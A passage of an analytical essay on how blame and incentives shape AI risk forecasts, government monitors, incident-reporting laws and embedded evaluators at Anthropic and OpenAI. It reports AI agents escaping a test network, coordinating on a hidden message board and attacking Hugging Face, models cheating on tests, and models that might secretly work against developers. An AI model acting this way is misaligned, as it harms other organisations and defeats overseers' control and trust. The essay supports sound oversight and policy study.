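Both researcher surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field. A more recent poll by the website Cybernews in October 2026 reached only 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30% of them thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI's long-term effects to be good. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports that, in 25 interviews, 20 researchers considered automated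 AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews were about that subject, which may have brought it to mind.

### The objection to AI Impacts' funders

AI Impacts has received money from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) and from Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers suspect that this influenced its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in 2023. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

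Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should ask about extinction. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she says misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

The funders had no obvious hold over the people who answered, most of whom had nothing to gain from AI Impacts. Funding is more likely to have affected which questions Grace's team asked and whom they invited. A group worried about extinction will ask about it, and then any number above zero can become a headline. But AI Impacts also published answers that don't help the case for alarm. In the survey, 34% of respondents said faster AI development would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one.

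The University College London team deserve the same scrutiny. They study the relations between science and society, and they concluded that policymakers should spend less time speculating about future risks and more on the social harms that the team's own field examines. Karanam's summary appeared on the website of a British research programme that was looking for partners in "responsible AI". The team and AI Impacts both reached conclusions that make their own work look more important, though both may be right.

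Both groups could settle part of the dispute by running a joint survey that asks the same researchers both questions. Half would answer the open question first, and half the probability question. If people who had just estimated the chance of extinction were more likely than the others to name it as their main worry, the critics of AI Impacts' framing would have evidence for their objection and could measure the size of the effect.

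### A forecast with a year in its title

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of programmers and then AI researchers during 2027. This sets off an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems build ever better successors. In one ending, the AIs wipe out humanity by 2030. Unlike most warnings about AI, the scenario gave critics something to check, because its title names a year.

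The title of *AI 2027* gives an earlier year than its team expected for the intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Other members expected it later still. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing the text would have been annoying.

Both dates can come from one set of beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance does not pass 50% until 2029, so the median is 2029. An honest forecaster could put either year on the cover. The choice of the earlier, more exciting year is the best evidence that a wish for attention shaped the scenario.

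In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They have also revised their dates several times, though not always for the same milestone.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | AI that can replace all of a company's programmers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
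| Early 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 (all the authors) |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the December revision. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. News coverage treated this as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, said that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. According to Longterm Wiki, the forecasters replied that newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing their old most likely year with their new median.

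The dates soon moved the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opened with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November METR, an independent organisation that measures AI's abilities, reported on three months it had spent inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, as saying that his median estimate for when an AI could take over AI research had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The *AI 2027* team wrote that, if METR was right, the acceleration was five months ahead of their original scenario.

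Money and attention don't easily explain this record. Donors who wanted alarm would not have welcomed the December revision, and people mocked the forecasters for it. Forecasters who openly change their minds also earn a reputation for honesty, so they gained something from the revisions. But they could have earned much of that reputation with smaller changes.

The November forecast deserves scrutiny because it came with a call to pause AI development, which the authors already favoured. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The condition is sensible because the authors hope people will heed the warning. But they could also use it as an excuse if the predicted AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, because OpenAI has already paused some of its training. They could limit this excuse by stating in advance how long a pause would have to last before they withdrew the forecast.

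People who worry about AI risk do not all accept the earliest forecasts. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher gave Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. thezvi thought some reactions to METR's report went too far, and put the chance of an AI able to take over AI research in 2027 below 50%.

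Sceptics' forecasts need grading too. In September 2026 the futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, pointed to flat results on real research tasks at OpenAI. METR's report, about six weeks later, was some evidence against this view, but it concerned a different company, and a doubling of speed is much less than an explosion. Sceptics' forecasts, like *AI 2027*, can state a pace of progress and a date that would prove them wrong.

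### Experts who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly asks a panel of AI experts the same kinds of questions. In 2026 it said recent results on AI tests suggested that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Portfolio reports that the median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Fear of looking foolish could make experts' forecasts too cautious, just as it may discourage academics from talking about extinction. But the public expected even less progress than the experts did on 71% of the panel's questions. For instance, the public estimated that AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the experts estimated 18%. Members of the public have no grants or scientific reputations to protect, so if the experts' forecasts are too low, the public's errors must have another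 cause. The simplest explanation is that people find it hard to imagine rapid growth continuing, and experts probably share this difficulty to some extent.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also made a mistake in the other direction. It asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this as the probability of the scenario. According to an update in *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the difference. The error made the result simpler and easier to quote, but it looks like ordinary carelessness.

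An expert can also underestimate AI's progress without underestimating its danger. For example, they may be wrong about how soon AI will solve a set of mathematics problems but right that companies will take years to reorganise around AI. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted by HotNews.ro, thinks the world's enormous inertia will delay full social change.

If advocates tend to predict too much and sceptics too little, each group errs in the direction its interests favour, but honest mistakes would produce the same pattern because people also join the group that matches their existing beliefs. A better test would ask both groups about dangerous abilities and about something that matters to neither cause, such as next year's price of computer memory. A group would look biased if it was accurate about memory prices but consistently too high (for advocates) or too low (for sceptics) on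 dangerous abilities.

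## Which way are government monitors of AI pushed?

A government body that watches AI for danger can miss a catastrophe, or it can raise alarms that hold back a growing industry. Which error it has more reason to fear depends on the politicians it answers to. In September 2026 the US president was arguing against restrictions on AI while the governor of California was asking for more. Monitors also depend on AI companies for access to models, which gives them a reason to be lenient about the companies' mistakes. There are documented cases of all these pressures, but nobody has measured whether they change what monitors report.

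Complaints about too much caution also arrive sooner than complaints about too little. When a regulator delays a launch, the company knows at once and can complain to a politician the same week. Blame for failing to warn of a catastrophe would be far heavier, but it may come only after the official has changed jobs.

### Politicians who want growth and politicians who want caution

On 26 September 2026 Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He had already dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A federal official who recommended holding back a model would have contradicted the president. This gave officials a reason to keep quiet, though it does not show that any of them did.

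Britain and the United States had both renamed their AI testing bodies and changed their tasks the year before. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not to work on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still tests models for security risks but is also supposed to help American companies and oppose foreign rules that burden them.

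A monitor with a narrower remit can be blamed for fewer failures. Nobody can blame AISI for overlooking a biased hiring program if finding one is no longer its job. The American change went further because it gave the monitor a stake in the industry's success. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974.

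In September 2025 the American center reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, performed worse than American ones and were much easier to hijack. An office charged with helping American companies would welcome that result, but the result may still be correct. Outside researchers could repeat the tests and check whether the center is as quick to publish unflattering comparisons between American models.

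AISI has not noticeably reduced its warnings under its new name. It has published some of the strongest evidence that AI models can hack. But hacking is a security threat, so the new remit encourages warnings about it. If the change has suppressed any warnings, they are more likely to be about the subjects AISI dropped.

In California the political pressure changed direction within two years. In 2024 eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers a safety bill, SB 1047, was meant to address were "hypothetical". He then vetoed the bill, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It would have required AI companies to undergo yearly outside audits and maintain a kill switch for their models. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to require a kill switch. The plans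 they produced two months later went beyond the old bill. The state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

This looks like the accountability ping-pong that Tetlock and Mellers describe in intelligence agencies. But Newsom had evidence in 2026 that he lacked in 2024, when agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company was still speculation. That evidence might have changed the mind even of someone who didn't care about blame. CalMatters notes that he is likely to run for president in 2028, so he also had a political reason to contrast himself with Trump.

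Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the attack and that his critics had been wrong. He was running for Congress at the time. Even if he was right about the coverage, the bill might not have prevented the attack, because auditors would have had to notice a weakness in the test network that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

### Testing by permission

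Neither AISI nor METR has the legal power to demand a model, so they test the ones that companies agree to provide. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation before it could be published. METR disclosed this and said it had not accepted that condition for its other published reports.

OpenAI also set limits when it let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that the two groups could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. Their report therefore covered the agents' actions in much more detail than the company's mistakes.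 It described how about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and about 700 joined the attack.

One would expect that pattern if companies mind stories about powerful models less than stories about careless managers. An evaluator who depends on access can report a frightening ability fairly safely, but takes a bigger risk by reporting negligence. Still, this is one case, and OpenAI also had reason to set limits because it could expect lawsuits and official inquiries. The investigators stated the limits openly, so readers could allow for them.

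It is hard to tell whether an evaluator that omits a detail embarrassing to a company is protecting itself or the public. Suppose publishing the detail carries a 10% chance that the company will withhold its next ten models. On average, one model would go untested as a result. Even an evaluator with no interest in its own survival might omit a minor detail to avoid that. An evaluator with a legal right of access to the models would not have to make this choice.

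Companies can also influence monitors as possible future employers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advises California on how to carry out its AI safety law. By the time the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published it, one of the report's writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. But two other writers had gone to Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work, and another to the state office that receives incident reports. An expert looking for a next job could therefore gain from pleasing either side. The moves do not show that anyone changed the advice.

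### What companies have to report

Monitors would depend less on goodwill under laws that make companies report their own accidents. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act does so from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
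|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| AI Act (EU) | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code interprets as 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

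None of these laws penalises a company for an honest report that turns out to be unnecessary. In California, any company that trains a model with enough computing power must report incidents, but only large developers can be penalised for failing to, under the clause reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Large developers are those with revenue above $500 million a year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

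American banks face the same uneven penalties, and they file millions of reports a year. Whether AI companies will do the same depends on what a report costs them. Write p for the chance that an incident legally counts as reportable, q for the chance that a regulator finds out about an unreported one and wins a penalty, F for the fine and c for the cost of reporting. A company that cares only about money reports when

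p > c / (qF).

Suppose q is 20%. If the fine is $1 million and a report costs $10,000 in lawyers' time, the company should report any incident with more than a 5% chance of counting. But if a report would probably lead to an inquiry costing $300,000, the company should never report, because the expected fine for not reporting is at most $200,000, even when the incident is certain to count. OpenAI's revenue is running at $50 billion a year, or about $1 million every ten minutes.

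The European penalty gives the opposite result. Three per cent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, so the same company facing the same $300,000 inquiry should report anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being legally reportable. These are maximum fines, and a company caught breaking the law would also lose customers and political goodwill. But the calculation implies that the European law is much more likely than California's to produce defensive reports.

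California makes reporting less risky for companies by exempting the reports from its public records law. SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a report to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. But the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature or the federal government, so a company can't be sure that an embarrassing one will stay private.

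For now, the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident probably matters more than the size of the fine. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use identical definitions. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

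An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had considered this less clear, because they thought the agents might have met the first two conditions of the fourth category, though the higher risk of catastrophe would be hard to prove. If a company does not have to report an attack on another business, it has little reason to send the state many reports of smaller mishaps.

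The first official count is due in January 2027, when the office must send the legislature an anonymised summary. A low number could mean that few incidents met the definition or that companies did not report them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The office could estimate what share it is missing by listing qualifying incidents that victims or journalists revealed and checking how many the companies had also reported. If they had reported four out of ten, the office would have reason to think that companies report fewer than half of all qualifying incidents. Outsiders cannot make this check from an anonymised summary.

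Newsom's November proposals would make more incidents reportable. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also asked for a broader law, one requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach other people's systems. OpenAI had already disclosed its worst incident, so it had less to lose from such a rule than a competitor that had disclosed nothing.

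A broader definition would also bring California closer to the banks' problem. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If every attempt were reportable, the office would have to read thousands of similar reports, because SB 53 requires it to review each one. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine reports and send less urgent ones periodically. They also warn that if companies must report the risks their assessments find, but the assessments don't have to meet a minimum standard, a company could avoid reporting by not looking for problems.

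### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for an international group of governments, describes an *evidence dilemma*. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act before they understand a danger, but the harm may come first if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The threshold formula covers only the choice between acting and not acting, but a government can also wait and learn. Suppose a needless rule would do society 10 units of harm, and having no rule would do 90 if the danger were real. The government thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Acting now then does 8 units of harm on average, and never acting does 18. If a year's research would settle the question, waiting does harm only if the danger is real and strikes within the year. If a real danger had a 10% chance of striking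 that soon, waiting would do 1.8 units of harm on average and would be the best choice. If that chance exceeded 44%, acting now would be better.

If the government could easily repeal a needless rule after a year, the loss from that mistake might be 2 units instead of 10. The expected loss from acting now would then be only 1.6 units, slightly less than from waiting. If the year's research settled nothing, the government would have taken the risk of waiting with little benefit. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when evidence arrives quickly and rules are hard to undo.

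Reporting duties are attractive under this reasoning because they cost little and produce evidence, which is why Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. But a duty that applies mostly after someone has been hurt produces evidence too late to prevent the first disaster. According to a California Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that had caused actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

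Officials could also use the dilemma as an excuse, saying after a disaster that the evidence had been inconclusive and after a needless rule that waiting had been too risky. To prevent this, they would have to state in advance what evidence would make them act. The international report cannot do this for them, because governments asked for a summary of the science without policy recommendations.

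### "Too early to tell"

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was "too early to tell" whether AI's hacking ability was growing faster than before. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it had estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

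AISI had good reasons for its caution. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts had timed themselves on those six. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of either model's ability. The second model's results also add less evidence than they seem to, because if those six tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, both models will look better than they are.

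An agency trying to avoid blame would not normally make its work as easy to check as AISI did. The phrase "too early to tell" looks like hedging because it cannot turn out to be wrong, but AISI made testable claims alongside it. It said that task length was doubling in months rather than years, and that its estimate of the doubling time would stay between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one earlier model were left out. It also explained what the tests lacked and said that it was building harder ones.

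AISI was cautious, but it also still gave advice. It told organisations to invest in basic security immediately, which makes sense whether the doubling time is 8 months or 4. The difference matters a great deal for slower decisions, because over three years ability would grow about 23-fold at the November rate and about 200-fold at the February rate. A probability would have been more useful to a ministry choosing computer systems that take three years to install. For example, AISI could have stated how likely the next leading model was to also beat the February trend, and anyone could have checked the forecast later.

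AISI's figures are more likely to be too low than too high. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task so that results are comparable, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Newer models benefit most from a higher limit, so the cap probably makes progress look slower as well. AISI's evidence has also shifted twice since November, both times towards faster progress. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised about as often in one direction as in the other. Two surprises are weak evidence, but several more in the same direction would suggest that AISI habitually estimates too low. Even then, fear of raising a false alarm might not be the cause, since independent experts have also underestimated AI progress.

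Ministers' summaries of AISI's work need separate scrutiny. AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, having tested more than 30 systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that early signs of abilities linked to autonomy had appeared "only in controlled experiments". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because AISI looks for such abilities by running controlled experiments and had little chance of finding them anywhere else. Researchers could look for political pressure by comparing each AISI report with the government's announcement of it and counting how many caveats and how many warnings were left out.

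## What makes warnings depend less on who will be blamed?

Forecasters have less reason to exaggerate or soften a warning if an honest mistake does them little harm. Five remedies aim to reduce the incentive to distort warnings: scoring every forecast, separating the probability from the decision, fixing thresholds in advance, protecting honest mistakes in law, and judging people by how they decided instead of by what happened. Scoring has the most evidence behind it but works worst for rare catastrophes. In AI, the main remedy so far is to let outsiders check the companies' work. These checks had begun by December 2026, mostly on terms the companies had negotiated.

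### Scoring every forecast

An intelligence analyst with years of good work can lose her reputation over one big mistake. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a full record of her forecasts would protect her, because managers could see whether the mistake was typical. Such a record could also protect whole agencies. In 2011 members of Congress treated the Arab uprisings as an intelligence failure, although few people had foreseen them, and the agencies had no record of their other forecasts about the region to put that failure in context. Including days when nothing happened would also remove the forecaster's dilemma, in which judging forecasts only after disasters rewards analysts who always predict them. On a full record, those analysts would score badly.

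Many intelligence officials and scholars reply that analysts' estimates can't be scored, because a single probability can't be wrong and every intelligence question is unique. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that the aim is to measure an analyst's accuracy over many estimates, not to determine the odds of a particular event. If the same questions kept coming up, an agency could look up how often each event had happened and would not need the analyst's judgement.

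Differences in how hard questions are to predict are a more serious problem. A forecaster who correctly gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets an average Brier penalty of 0.25. One who correctly gives a one in 13 chance that the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace gets about 0.07, without being any more skilled. Managers should therefore compare only analysts who work on similar questions, or have someone independent rate each question's predictability in advance. Someone else should also choose the questions, because an analyst who fears a bad score could otherwise stick to easy ones.

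Analysts would not have to publish numbers. They could record a figure privately, or their agency could count how often the events they called "unlikely" happened. Nor would it cost much. Abbot Smith, an intelligence official, estimated in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people checking one judgement a day each would keep up. (With weekends off it would take five.)

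US intelligence has sponsored forecasting contests that drew hundreds of thousands of predictions from people inside and outside the agencies, but those were not the estimates that officials read. The Canadian study by Mandel and Barnes came closer to scoring what officials read, because it used forecasts from real reports. About two-thirds of those forecasts were clear enough to score. These projects show that scoring is possible, but not that it makes analysts braver. Testing that would require comparing the warnings of analysts whose forecasts are scored with those of analysts whose forecasts aren't.

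A forecaster's score on rare disasters is weak evidence of skill. Suppose one analyst gives each of 50 separate dangers a 1% chance, another gives each a 3% chance, and one disaster happens. The chance of exactly one disaster was 31% if the first analyst was right and 34% if the second was, so the result barely helps us tell which analyst was right. People who monitor AI could forecast smaller events that happen more often, such as whether the next model will pass a particular hacking test. But someone who is good at predicting test results may still be bad at predicting catastrophes.

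### Separating the probability from the decision

A scientist could state the chance of an eruption and leave an official to decide whether to evacuate. The scientist would then answer for how well calibrated her forecasts were, and the official for how he weighed a missed eruption against a false alarm. In the L'Aquila earthquake case, these roles were so confused that three courts had to work out who was responsible for what.

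One objection is that ordinary people need advice rather than percentages. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this with 240 students at an American university, who each played 100 rounds of a game. In each round, a student could pay for safety or risk losing 100 tokens. Safety cost 25 tokens for half the students and 75 for the rest. The chance of a loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%. By the threshold formula, a student who faced the 75-token price should have paid only when the chance of a loss exceeded 75%.

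Each round, some students saw the probability, some saw a recommendation based on it, some saw both, and some saw neither. The table shows how often they chose the action with the better average result.

| What students saw | Safety costs 75, better to take the risk | Safety costs 75, better to pay | Safety costs 25, better to pay | Safety costs 25, better to take the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
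| Neither | 77% | 22% | 70% | 28% |
| Probability | 81% | 88% | 78% | 94% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 62% | 87% | 68% |
| Both | 83% | 82% | 83% | 91% |

The second column of results is closest to a disaster warning, because safety is expensive and usually not worth buying, but is worth buying in these rounds. Students who saw the probability paid for it 88% of the time, while those who saw only the recommendation paid 62% of the time. Recommendations worked better when they told students to do what they would normally have done. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as one of the paper's benchmarks implies, every group that got a forecast chose well in 80–85% of rounds, so the format affected which mistakes students made more than how many they made.

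Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of recommendations partly to a cry-wolf effect. Students were less willing to abandon their usual choice when a forecast called for it if more of the earlier forecasts had been wrong. They estimate that each earlier error cut the odds of following such a forecast by about 5% if students could see probabilities and 9% if they saw only recommendations. A recommendation sounds certain, so it may lose more trust when it fails. In a second study with 118 students, explaining how the recommendation was calculated did not significantly improve their choices.

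The stakes were tiny, since losing 100 tokens cost a student ten cents. Losses were also common, and students knew exactly what staying safe and suffering a loss would each cost them, unlike residents near a volcano. The experiment supports giving people probabilities, but the forecasts came from a computer rather than from scientists who could lose their jobs, so it did not test whether giving probabilities frees scientists from blame.

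Officials can undermine the separation by pressing scientists for a convenient probability, or by saying afterwards that the scientists made the decision. Both would be harder if scientists published their probability before officials acted and officials had to publish the threshold they used.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

If a government decides while a volcano is quiet that a 10% chance of an eruption triggers an evacuation, the person who later orders one is only applying a rule. Critics of a false alarm then have to argue with everyone who approved the rule. AI companies' capability thresholds work similarly, except that each company writes the rule it must follow.

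In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4 as promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but according to Obsolete, the policy still lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the company had also promised. Anthropic's online list of changes did not highlight the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy of the policy discussed it.

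A company that can rewrite its rule can declare the rule out of date instead of denying that a model is dangerous. Forbidding all changes would be a mistake, because nobody in 2023 knew which tests would be useful two years later. A company could instead apply each change only to models it starts training at least six months later, and say whether any current model would have crossed the old threshold. This would help outsiders judge whether the company changed the rule to improve it or to avoid it.

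A fixed rule still leaves room for judgement, because someone has to decide whether the evidence meets it. The rule can also be bad, like the Australian fire-weather targets that would reward forecasters for changing their threshold during the year.

### Protecting honest mistakes

A law could protect people who give an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong, but it would have to cover both false alarms and mistaken reassurance. American banks are protected only when they raise a false alarm, which encourages them to report too much. A law that protected only mistaken reassurance would encourage people to warn too little.

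Deciding what such a law should excuse is harder. It would have spared the L'Aquila scientists, who rightly considered a large earthquake unlikely. But if it protected anyone who was honest, it might also have spared Bernardo De Bernardinis, who may have believed his own reassurances. If it protected only people who had taken reasonable care, a judge would have to assess their care after a disaster, when outcome bias is especially likely.

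A law could limit that danger by protecting only experts who wrote down their probability estimates and reasons before the event. A judge could then compare the note with the evidence available at the time, much as the Conseil d'État did when it upheld the evacuation of Guadeloupe. For AI, such a law might protect an evaluator who wrongly judged that a model was below a capability threshold. It should not excuse a company for running agents on a network they could escape from, or for hiding an attack, because neither is a forecasting error.

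There is little evidence that legal protection makes experts' warnings more accurate. Several Italian advisers resigned after the 2012 verdict, but this suggests only that some experts won't serve without protection. Legal protection also doesn't stop newspapers from ridiculing them.

### Judging how people decided

Outcome bias would matter less if managers judged how a forecaster reached her conclusion instead of whether the disaster happened. US intelligence already does this to some extent. Since 2007 an office under the Director of National Intelligence has reviewed whether reports use all the available sources, express uncertainty properly and consider alternatives. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that analysts could meet all these standards and still be inaccurate. Tetlock and Mellers, whom they quote, call the practice a "massive institutional bet" on the agencies' own theory of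 good judgement.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether judging people on how they decide, rather than on the result, leads to better decisions. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who expected to be judged on how they made a decision put less extra money into a failing product than those who expected to be judged on the result. In 2017 Welton Chang and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters judged on accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but those judged on their reasoning were better at passing on useful knowledge to others. Judging people on both produced more accurate forecasts than judging them on reasoning alone.

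The tournament scored forecasters on many questions, including those where nothing dramatic happened. It therefore suggests judging forecasters by their accuracy when they make many forecasts that someone can check, but it does not support blaming people after a single disaster. For a danger that may come only once, managers have little to judge except the forecaster's reasoning.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

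In a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work permanently inside Anthropic. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Most of this work involves judging the company's process before anything goes wrong. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

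Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, for an evaluator to be independent, the AI company should not own it, make its payment depend on the findings, or have other significant business with it. Accenture seems to fail the last condition. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

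METR's arrangement is stronger. By mid-October, six of its staff had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. METR covers its own costs and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

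As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by firms that are new to it. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing what Anthropic says about biological and chemical weapons, also needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

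Accenture has more to lose from a false alarm than METR does, because it could lose a client if its warning delayed a launch. METR would lose no fee, but it would lose its access if Anthropic ended the arrangement. A missed danger would embarrass both evaluators, and probably METR more, since judging these dangers is its main work. These are inferences from their interests. METR's November report on Anthropic's faster progress shows that METR can publish an alarming result, but accusing Anthropic of negligence would be harder.

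Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank does not choose its examiners and can't dismiss them.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
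- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, a narrower job than it had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of the four jobs is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rules make it easier to report what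 a model did than to report what a manager ignored.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues have a reason to tell evaluators less.

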